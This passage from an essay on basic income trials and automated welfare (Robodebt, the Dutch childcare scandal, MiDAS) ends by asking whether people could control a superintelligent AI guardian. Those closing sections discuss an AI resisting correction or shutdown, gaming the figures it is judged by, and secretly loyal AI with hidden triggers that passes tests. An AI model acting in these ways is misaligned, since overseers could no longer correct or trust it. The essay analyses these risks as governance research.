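The German researchers tested whether the payments made recipients choosier about work, as one would expect if money gives people the power to say no. They asked people what monthly pay they would need to accept a new job. Recipients said €2,424 on average and the comparison group said €2,497, a difference well within the range of chance. Both groups said they would quit if their pay fell by about 11 percent. Recipients sent out fewer job applications and, to the researchers' surprise, changed employers no more often than the comparison group.

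American recipients spent an average of 0.8 months longer between jobs than the comparison group, whose average was 7.8 months. The extra time did not lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and they could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents.

These results are disappointing for supporters of UBI, but the trials were a weak test of their claim. A payment that stops after three years is a poor reason to leave a permanent job. Having one trial participant among a thousand workers also gives an employer no reason to improve conditions.

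When everyone in a Kenyan village received money at once, local wages for farm and construction work rose. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this mostly to higher demand for labor, though villagers also wanted somewhat more pay before they would accept a public works job. The UBI piloters network (2026) reports in *Newsletter 33* that a small trial in three Indigenous communities in Peru found that cash let people cut back on insecure wage work elsewhere and spend more time on their own farms. But the evaluation surveyed only 82 people, and the program also trained them in managing money and in Indigenous rights.

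There is little sign that cash makes people leave their partners. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in marriage or divorce. In the 1970s, researchers reported that a negative income tax trial in Seattle and Denver had broken up marriages, but a later analysis of the same data disputed this. The Kenyan payments go to each adult individually, so a woman who leaves her husband keeps hers. Reports of domestic violence fell by similar amounts under all three kinds of payment, although only the fall in the lump-sum villages was statistically significant. If the effect is real, having her own money may help a woman even when she stays with her husband.

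### Why Germans felt better and Americans did not

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that people who received the German payments felt more autonomy and a stronger sense of purpose. The payments improved their mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 62nd percentile. Recipients saved about a third of the money, gave 7 or 8 percent of it to others, slept longer and saw more of their friends. On an index of mental health and wellbeing, most of the improvement remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

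In the trial, American recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second they were level with the comparison group again. Their physical health did not improve significantly either. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that they spent most of what they received, and that more than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

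Bohmann and colleagues think the main difference was how much control each person had over the money. The Germans lived alone when the trial began, whereas the average American household had three members, who would each have $333 if they shared $1,000 equally. Germans also have better health insurance and public benefits to fall back on. The usual rule that an extra dollar helps a poorer person more would predict the opposite result, because the German recipients were less poor than the American ones.

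The way people joined the trials may also matter. More than two million people answered a public call for the German experiment, which was well publicized as a test of basic income. Most of the Americans responded to a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. Enthusiasts for basic income may have had better plans for the money, or wanting the trial to succeed may have influenced their answers about their mood. Bohmann and colleagues checked for several such biases and think they are unlikely to explain the results. But the experiment had so few recipients that researchers should repeat it before governments rely on it.

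Finnish recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and felt less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). They received little extra money, which suggests that the lack of conditions may itself help. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

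In Kenya, depression fell under all three kinds of payment, and most of the extra spending in villages with 12-year payments went on food. Yet people in those villages became less likely to believe that their own actions determined what happened to them. Banerjee and colleagues call this puzzling. The villagers may have been right, because a foreign charity had picked their village by lottery and would provide much of their income for the next decade.

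The same people made more ambitious plans. By the time of the survey, villagers promised 12 years of payments had received about as much money as those promised 2 years, so any difference between them came mainly from what they expected in the future. Those with the longer promise appear to have started more businesses. They also put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. A reliable income can therefore let people do more with their lives even if it makes them feel more dependent.

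### What the trials could not test

Most of the payments were temporary, so recipients had good reason to keep their jobs. Permanent schemes exist, but they pay little. The Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 a quarter in late 2025. *How basic income became impossible to ignore* (Prochazka, 2026) counts a sovereign state's recurring payments among the milestones of the basic income movement's last ten years, but $200 a quarter is too little to live on.

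Outsiders also paid for much of this. About 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, and recipients paid no new tax to finance it. The modest American UBI described earlier would take half of people's first $24,000 in earnings, which would give them a reason to work less that was absent from the American and German trials.

Local trials cannot show how a whole country would change, either. A landlord in Dallas will not raise rents if a few hundred people in the region get an extra $1,000 a month, but he might if all his tenants did. Attitudes could also shift if many people stopped working. A young person might find it easier to refuse a job if half her friends had done so.

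The largest gap in the evidence is that every trial took place where employers still needed people. A warehouse worker can bargain by threatening to quit because her manager wants her to stay. If a robot can do her job for less, he will let her go. A guaranteed income would still help her leave a violent partner or turn down degrading work, but it would no longer give her much power to bargain with employers. Automation, the prospect that has made UBI popular, would therefore weaken one of the best arguments for it.

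### People who already live without work

Lottery winners are the closest example of people with a large permanent guarantee. In The Patriot Post's *New Study Exposes the Problem With Unconditional Aid* (2024), Kevin Corinth cites research finding that American winners earned about 50 cents less for every dollar they won. That effect is larger than the one in the Illinois and Texas trial, but Swedish studies and an older American study found smaller effects. More than a decade after winning, Swedes who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than other players, though their mental health was not clearly better.

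A large sum without conditions does not generally ruin people's lives. But lottery winners own their money and nobody can cut it off, so they are more like citizens with their own capital than people on a UBI. They also live in a society where most adults work, and they can usually go back to a job if they get bored.

Long-term unemployment looks much worse. In the early 1930s, Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books and dropped out of clubs. But many families were living on small benefits that would eventually run out, so the effects of idleness are hard to separate from those of poverty and worry.

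Using German survey data, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became considerably happier when they officially retired, although their daily lives changed little. People who retired from a job were about as happy as before. The most likely reason is that nobody expects pensioners to work. In Britain, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people less when many others around them were also out of work. Much of the harm from unemployment may therefore come from shame, which could fade if machines did most jobs.

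Retirement is only a partial comparison, because most pensioners have friends and habits from decades of work and a 22-year-old whom no employer will ever need does not. She may find a purpose in sport, religion, study or looking after people, but no experiment has followed a generation that grew up without expecting to work.

### Money without a say

A payment can be unconditional even if its recipients have no influence over the payer. The American recipients could spend their $1,000 as they liked, but OpenResearch and its partners decided how much to pay and when to stop. An unemployed German, by contrast, has to look for work to keep her benefit, but she can vote for the parliament that makes the rules and challenge a decision in court.

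Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina have both kinds of freedom. Since 1996 they have received an unconditional share of their casino's profits, and they elect the council that governs the tribe. Researchers found that parents did not work less, and that children from the poorest families completed about one more year of school. These payments are a better model for a permanent floor than most of the trials, though they too began in a place where people could find jobs.

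Mureithi warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of AI while ownership stays concentrated. People who received it might truthfully say they felt secure and free, since they would have no boss and no bills to worry about. A survey about autonomy in daily life would not measure whether they could stop the company from halving the payment.

For someone with a job, a universal basic income is a second source of income, which makes her less dependent on her employer. If wages disappear and it becomes her only income, whoever controls it has the kind of power over her that a sole employer once had. Some philosophers define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. By that standard, she would be unfree even if every payment arrived on time. She would be safer with a vote, a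 right of appeal and some income from another source. Voting alone would not fully protect her, because elected politicians can cut the payments, as they did with Alaska's dividend.

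## Can AI run benefits without taking decisions away from people?

Even when a parliament promises everyone an income, a benefits office decides whether a particular person gets it. The Dutch benefits office will pay out about €22 billion in 2026 through 8.3 million separate benefits, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). That is too many to process by hand, so the office has to use software for much of the work.

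Take a cleaner whose hours have fallen and who can no longer pay her rent. Her claim goes through up to six steps, and software can help with each:

| Step | What software can do | What a mistake does to her |
|---|---|---|
| Finding eligible people | Search tax, school or phone records for people who may qualify | She never hears about the benefit |
| Deciding | Compare her income and rent with the rules | She gets nothing, or too little |
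| Paying | Send the money on a fixed date | She pays her rent late |
| Checking for fraud | Compare records and pick files for review | She comes under suspicion |
| Recovering money | Calculate a debt and take it from her wages or tax refund | She loses money she was living on |
| Hearing appeals | Gather documents and draft rulings | A wrong decision stands |

A mistake in fraud checks or debt recovery can leave a claimant worse off than if she had never applied, and the worst failures have happened in these two areas.

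### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to help people who had lost work in the pandemic, but it had no up-to-date register of who was poor. It set up a program called Novissi. People joined by dialing a code on a basic mobile phone and received the money on the same phone. At first the government chose recipients mainly by where they lived and the occupation listed on their voter card.

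Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend the program to poor rural areas, as they describe in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022). They used satellite images and survey data to pick the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. Then they surveyed about 10,000 phone users on their living standards and trained a model to estimate a person's daily spending from patterns in calls, texts and mobile payments. People in those cantons qualified if their estimated spending was below $1.25 a day.

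Togo's phone model wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing by area, which was the government's alternative. But it left out 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. There was only enough money to pay 29 percent of people in the chosen areas, so a lottery would have missed 71 percent of the poorest. The phone model missed about half of them. It also could not find people who had no phone.

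In an emergency, that is an improvement. It would be a poor way to run a permanent floor, because people the model rejects cannot tell what in their phone records counted against them. Some people will also change how they use their phones once they learn that it affects the decision.

### Why most people flagged for fraud are honest

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 percent of them cheat. A system catches 95 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest people.

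| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest people | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,900 people flagged, 84 percent are honest. An official who treated every flag as proof would accuse about five honest people for each cheat. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. To keep honest people below half of those flagged, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 percent of honest claimants.

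A second check can greatly reduce false accusations if it is independent of the first. Suppose an official examines each flagged file independently and is as accurate as the system. She confirms about 902 of the cheats and wrongly accuses about 248 honest people, so 22 percent of the people she accuses are honest. If she just approves the flags, that share stays at 84 percent. It will also stay high if she relies on the same faulty wage records as the software, because she will repeat its mistakes.

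Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for detecting fraud in welfare applications, then dropped it after trying it on real applicants. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that in the trial, the bias shifted to different groups and the model did no better than caseworkers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance toward childcare and have to pay part of the cost themselves. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year and should have contributed €1,000, but could prove that she had paid only €800. Under what officials called an "all or nothing" approach, the tax authority could set her allowance at zero and demand back the full €10,000. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused her a personal repayment plan, and she had to repay about €417 a month for two years.

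The law left little room for leniency. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause letting officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that the cabinet declined, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to operate like a machine. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

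Software made it easier to find parents to pursue. From 2013, a model trained on past applications scored new ones for risk, and it counted not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who received the high-scoring files could not see why they had scored high. The office also had a financial reason to find mistakes, because it had to recover the €25 million a year it received for extra checks by cutting wrongly awarded benefits.

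But people checked those files by hand. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents at suspect childcare agencies before investigating anyone individually. "They were not automated decisions," a witness told a parliamentary hearing, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, blamed all three branches of government and warned that it could happen again.

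The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the government had recognized 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of that went to the main compensation payments. Each victim gets at least €30,000, and members of parliament have since asked the government whether some parents received more than they had lost.

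### Debts calculated from averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a faulty calculation. Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and lives on benefits from January to June. While on benefits, he correctly reports no earnings. The tax office has a record only of the A$26,000 he earned over the year. Robodebt would spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and treat him as if he had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

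The waiter then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from a restaurant that had closed years before. If he did not, the estimate became a debt, which the government could deduct from his later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected A$751 million of that. Some people killed themselves after receiving a demand.

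Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal that reached the cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal."

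A first settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million. The Royal Commission uncovered documents that led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026, of up to A$475 million more in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share. Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment and wait, possibly until July 2028. Robodebt was the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily (2026) reports that it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

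Michigan made much the same mistake with MiDAS, its system for unemployment insurance. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." From October 2013 to August 2015, the system compared what employers reported paying with the weeks in which people had claimed benefits. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. Failing to answer led to a finding of fraud, as did some multiple-choice answers.

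Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread them evenly over the weeks. This caused 72 percent of the reversals of fraud determinations in one batch of cases, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

After a full review, Michigan reported that it had reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, and still reversed 44 percent of 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator (Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)). Most of the people cleared had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The investigators may have had different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not measure exactly how much they helped. The widely quoted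 figure that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time comes from a review of only some cases (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)).

### What better software would have fixed

| | What the software did | What people had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged yearly income, as its designers intended | To use averaging without legal authority, and to make people disprove their debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Used citizenship to score risk, and gave officials no reasons | To demand full repayment for small errors, and to fund checks from the money recovered |
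| MiDAS | Averaged quarterly wages and treated silence as fraud | To let a computer impose penalties that no official had checked |

The Dutch risk model had a serious fault, but most of the harm came from the items in the right-hand column. A more capable AI would have made the same error in averaging the waiter's income, and made it faster. It might have noticed that the averaging was illegal, but the department's lawyers noticed that too, and the averaging still went ahead.

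Each government was also trying to save money. Michigan's agency had borrowed during the Great Recession and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). AI could create the same pressure everywhere if it reduces revenue from wage taxes while more people claim benefits.

### Who can stop an unlawful system

Several bodies can correct a benefits office, but their powers differ a good deal:

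| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Tribunal | Cancel or replace the decision in one person's case |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints and recommend changes |
| Auditor | Inspect records and systems, and report to the legislature |
| Data protection authority | Order an office to stop using certain data, and in many countries fine it |
| Court | Declare a practice unlawful and order refunds, damages or a deadline |
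| Public inquiry | Question ministers and officials under oath, and recommend changes |

Australia's tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept averaging everyone else's income. The Dutch ombudsman had criticized harsh fraud policy since 2010, with little effect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a section on the checks that might have stopped Robodebt "but did not or could not." Services Australia says the government has accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

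Courts can give orders, but an office may be unable or unwilling to obey them. By the end of 2025, Dutch judges had set 17,937 deadlines for the agency that compensates parents, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

Most people never reach a judge. Michigan offered an internal review, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal to a commission and finally the courts. Yet people appealed only about 7 percent of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, and about 70 percent of the findings that weren't appealed turned out to be wrong. One claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline because the agency's messages had not reached him, and interest and penalties raised his debt above $8,000.

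Appealing on time did not always protect people either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested within the deadline. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and did not accept until three months later that he had been entitled to every payment. The court ruled that people like him could seek damages from the state. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in 2024 (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

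But in a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeals court gave two supervising officials immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly established that such notices and appeal procedures were inadequate.

A benefits office that keeps losing cases on the same point should have to appeal to a higher court or stop the disputed practice. Under such a rule, Australia's Robodebt scheme could have ended in 2017.

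### What benefit offices use now, and what the law allows

Britain's welfare department uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, which officials then decide on. Its own analysis, which the Guardian published in late 2024, found that the model treated people differently by age, disability and nationality. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also use AI to look for benefit fraud. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-based fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that drafts rulings in unemployment appeals for a human referee to review.

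The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear whether this category includes a model that only chooses whose file to check. Authorities will have to assess the effect on people's rights, tell people that they are using AI, and put it under the charge of trained staff who know how easy it is to trust a machine too much. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that harms them.

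These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Act also leaves a large gap by not counting software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. The EU's data protection law is broader and gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that a computer makes alone, however simple the software. But national laws can make exceptions. Germany, for example, lets its benefit agencies issue fully automated decisions when nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it.

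The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. White House guidance from 2025 requires human oversight and a way to appeal when federal agencies use AI for decisions like these. The guidance does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance.

### AI may grant, but only a person may refuse

One simple rule would cover all software. AI may grant help, but only an accountable person may refuse or withdraw it. If the cleaner's payslips and lease match the official records, software pays her the same day. If they don't, a named official must examine her case, give reasons, and defend them if she appeals. The rule favors the claimant because a wrong refusal hurts her more than a wrong payment hurts the office. She may lose her home if she is wrongly refused $500, while an office that wrongly pays it loses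 only that amount.

The rule would have done the most good in Michigan, where 40,195 fraud findings would have had to wait for an investigator. It would also have slowed Robodebt. The department used to review about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and the automated scheme sent out that many letters in a week at its peak. Officials applying the same unlawful formula would have made the same mistake, but in far fewer cases, and there would have been more staff to notice it. The rule would have changed little in the Netherlands, where people were already making the decisions under a cruel law.

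A government could get around the rule without formally breaking it. If software grants the cleaner $600 when she is entitled to $900, it has refused her $300, so any award below what she claimed should also go to a person. An office can also leave a claim unanswered. In December 2022, Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not paid the claims in nearly 80 percent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims were probably fake, but an honest claimant among them had no money and no refusal to appeal. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the office pays until a person decides.

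The rule also fails when the budget is fixed. Togo had money for 29 percent of people in the chosen areas, so each payment the model granted left less for other people. No official could have reviewed all the resulting refusals during a pandemic. The rule works better for a guaranteed floor, where everyone who qualifies gets paid, than for rationed aid.

Automatic approval would attract fraud, because thieves could learn which applications get through. In 2013 Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected benefits using fake addresses, and the outcry led to much of the harsh policy that followed. Michigan's MiDAS system had wrongly accused people of fraud, but during the pandemic the state made the opposite mistake and paid out at least $3.9 billion improperly (Bridge Michigan). Much of that came from an application form that asked the wrong questions, which a fraud model would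 not have fixed.

Suspected identity theft needs different treatment from other doubtful claims, because the office can't recover money from someone it can't find. Software should be able to hold a payment for a few days until the applicant proves who she is, in person if necessary. Once she has, paying her during a longer check costs fairly little. In the example of 100,000 claimants, suppose the benefit is $1,000 a month and each check takes a month. Paying all 5,900 flagged people during the check costs $5.9 million, of which $950,000, or about 1 percent of the month's payments to all claimants, goes to cheats. The other 4,950 flagged people are honest and would otherwise go a month without benefits.

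The Dutch figures allow a rough estimate of what human review would cost in wages. If software approved 90 percent of the 8.3 million benefits and officials spent an hour on each of the rest, the work would take about 550 officials. At €80,000 each, they would cost €44 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the money paid out. If each case took four hours, the cost would still be under 1 percent. The €6.9 billion that the government has spent on repairing the scandal would pay those 550 officials for more than 150 years.

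The hardest problem is that officials often approve whatever the software recommends. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but the campaign group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A clerk who goes along with the software is rarely blamed when it is wrong, and disagreeing takes time she may not have.

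An official's signature is therefore not enough. An office could have officials reach their own view before they see the software's, at least in a sample of cases. It could include files that it knows the software got wrong and count how many officials catch the errors. It could also suspend the software when refusals in one district jump, as Civic AI's imaginary city does with its flood assistant. These checks take staff time, so a government looking for savings will be tempted to require only the signature.

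Officials also refuse people unfairly when no computer is involved, and AI could help catch these cases. Software could check every refusal and send the doubtful ones to a second official, in a review that could not leave anyone worse off. This would help people who never appeal, a group that included more than nine in ten of those accused in Michigan.

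## Can people hold a more capable guardian to account?

When a man with severe dementia can no longer manage his money, a court may appoint a guardian to do it for him. The guardian usually has to send the court regular accounts. The man cannot tell whether the accounts are honest, but a judge can, and she can dismiss a guardian who steals. Few claimants could audit a benefits office either, but courts and auditors employ people who understand it as well as its own officials do.

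An AI guardian far more capable than any human would have no such judge above it. It could predict how voters, ministers and auditors would react to each decision, but they might not be able to follow its reasons.

### Four arguments about the right to rule

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they would know what was good for everyone. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need great knowledge and the virtue to use it for others' benefit, and he thought no group had ever shown it had both. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that a machine might meet the demand for knowledge. This part of Dahl's case is therefore weaker against an AI than against philosophers. Dahl also distinguished delegating decisions from giving up control, a distinction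 that applies to any guardian. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, but she can refuse the operation or find another surgeon.

The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. His reply to them is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her neighbor should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to lock his fridge. An AI that knew a family would be healthier with food parcels than with cash would have a good reason to advise them but would need some other reason to overrule them.

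Joseph Raz's theory offers the strongest case for a guardian's authority. He held that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgment. In a famine, everyone has reason to want the grain to reach the hungry, so if an AI could distribute it better than officials, the AI would have a claim to decide where it went. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. People also need some way to tell that following the authority works, and most of them would have to judge by its record.

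Philip Pettit, whose work is the main modern source of the idea of non-domination, sets the strictest standard. A slave whose master never beats him is still unfree, because the master could beat him at any time. By the same reasoning, a guardian that could stop anyone's income would dominate everyone, however kind it was, unless they shared effective control over it.

This standard can seem too strict for someone in danger. If an army is starving a woman's province, she already lives under a master, and a guardian that broke the siege would at least be a kinder one. Pettit's argument supports limiting the guardian's power afterward, but it is a poor reason for her to refuse help. Still, his objection and Estlund's would apply even to a perfectly wise AI, so better training alone cannot answer them.

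### Six tests

Rost, who runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, combined these theories with others to produce six tests in April 2026. A proposal must pass all six to be adequate. He applied them to an imaginary superintelligent AI with a limited task, such as checking that states keep a treaty. A constitution sets the AI's powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI, and it needs regular reauthorization. He also assumes it honestly tries to do its job.

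The table applies the tests to two familiar institutions and to an AI that guarantees the floor. The verdicts in the last column are about Rost's imaginary AI, which would have most of the same problems as the guardian.

| Test | Central bank or constitutional court | AI that guarantees the floor | Verdict on the imaginary AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** can people judge the reasons for its decisions? | The court publishes its reasoning, which any patient reader can follow | It can give reasons, but people may be unable to check them | Fails, and needs new theory |
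| **Accountability:** can someone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Legislators question the bank's governor, compare inflation with the target and can choose a successor | Legislators may not understand its answers, and it has no career to lose | Depends on technical progress |
| **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down? | A legislature can change the bank's mandate | It has to accept changes that it could resist | Depends on technical progress |
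| **Non-domination:** can people contest and control its power? | Neither the bank nor the court has an army | It may be strong enough to ignore an order to stop | Fails, and needs new theory |
| **Limited scope:** does it keep to tasks that others cannot do? | The bank sets interest rates and leaves taxes to parliament | It could do almost any public job better, so people keep giving it more | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
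| **Resilience:** can society cope if it breaks down? | Lower courts still hear cases if the constitutional court cannot sit | Everyone's income may stop at once | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

Rost therefore finds four structural failures, which persist however engineers build the AI. He thinks an independent body with the power to enforce limits might keep the AI to its task, and that several AIs checking one another might prevent a total breakdown. He sees no similar fix for legitimacy or non-domination, because existing theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

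The claim that legitimacy fails depends on a distinction between reasons that someone has hidden and reasons that are too difficult for people to understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine sentences. Anyone with access to COMPAS could understand it, but people might be unable to understand a superintelligent AI's reasoning even if they could inspect every step. Rost accepts that if better tools made that reasoning understandable, legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

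An AI that can resist correction will be corrigible only if its goals lead it to accept correction, or if some built-in barrier holds however capable it becomes. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either. An AI too weak to resist would also be too weak for the job that supporters of a guardian have in mind. Rost leaves open a more hopeful possibility, that a capable AI would conclude for itself that it governs better when people trust it and can correct it.

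### Why the checks fail together

The checks on a central bank make up for each other's weaknesses. A legislature can hold the bank to account even when the bank is vague about its reasoning, because legislators know whether prices are rising. If the bank's answers are poor, politicians can replace the governor when her term ends.

Rost observes that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to judge the authority independently. People who cannot follow an AI's reasoning will struggle to question it in a hearing or to show a court that it has abused its power. Suppose three checks each miss a fifth of serious abuses. If they fail independently, fewer than 1 in 100 abuses will get past all three. But if they all rely on figures that only the guardian can interpret, all three may miss the same fifth.

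The argument is weaker as a proof that people could never control a superior AI. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. He does not show how capable an AI would have to be to reach that point, and the answer probably varies by task. For example, an AI could be far better than its overseers at designing medicines while they could still count the people it had fed.

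Overseers could also use other AIs to help them. Rost considers a single AI because that is the simplest case, and he says several with different goals might change the result. The other AIs would need to differ from the guardian, since an auditor trained the same way could miss the same things.

His rule that one failure is enough is also very demanding. He grants that existing institutions do not pass all six tests perfectly, and discusses the European Commission's continuing problems with non-domination. A failed test is a good reason to give an AI less power, but it does not show that the AI would be worse than the government it replaced.

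### Do people have to understand a guardian to control it?

Passengers judge an airline by whether its planes arrive, though few could explain how a jet engine works. Judging by results suits the social floor better than most of politics, because a pensioner knows whether her money came and a father knows whether the clinic treated his son. Rost himself suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

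Recipients would still miss some failures. A guardian could pay everyone on time for twenty years while running down the reserves. People can catch this without understanding the guardian, by counting what is in the warehouses. Recipients also cannot see who has been left out. If a guardian serves 10 million people and overlooks another 20,000, nearly everyone will report that it works well. A random survey of 5,000 residents would include about ten of the people it overlooked, enough to raise an alarm, provided interviewers could find people with no address.

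Rare disasters are harder to judge from results. Suppose a guardian has made 600 monthly payments in fifty years without a failure. If its true chance of failing were 0.5 percent a month, it would still have a 5 percent chance of such a record:

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Fifty perfect years therefore cannot rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of nearly 6 percent a year.

A capable guardian could also influence the measures people use to judge it. An office judged on whether it answers calls within a minute may score well by hanging up on callers quickly, and a superintelligent AI would find subtler ways to raise its score. People would have to gather their own figures and sometimes change what they measure without warning.

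Judging a guardian's results is of little use unless people can act on their judgment, and their ability to act depends more on the guardian's power than on its intelligence. A chess program plays far better than its owner, but he can switch it off whenever he likes. People could similarly replace an AI that only calculates and sends payments, as long as they control the bank accounts and the electricity, even if it tried to talk them out of it and they found it hard to tell good advice from manipulation. But a guardian strong enough to get food past a hostile army could also defeat an attempt to dismiss it.

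People can therefore probably control an AI guarantor that has no means of force, even if they do not understand it, but the case for a guardian depends on giving it those means.

### Whoever controls the guardian controls everyone else

A guardian can also do harm by obeying the wrong people. In Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up stands near polling stations to scan the cards people used to claim state benefits. Voters had reason to fear losing their food even if nobody threatened to take it away. Someone who took control of a guardian would have this kind of power over everyone who relied on it, and could cut off a district or an individual critic with a single instruction.

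Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group might seize a state by using AI in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The report describes three dangers, and each has a version for the floor:

- **Open loyalty to a leader:** A president replaces benefits officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow his orders even when he breaks the law.
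- **Secret loyalty:** A developer trains the guardian to serve him when he gives a hidden signal. It behaves perfectly in every test that does not include the signal.
- **Exclusive access:** A company or agency keeps its most capable AI to itself and uses it to outwit everyone who is supposed to oversee the guardian.

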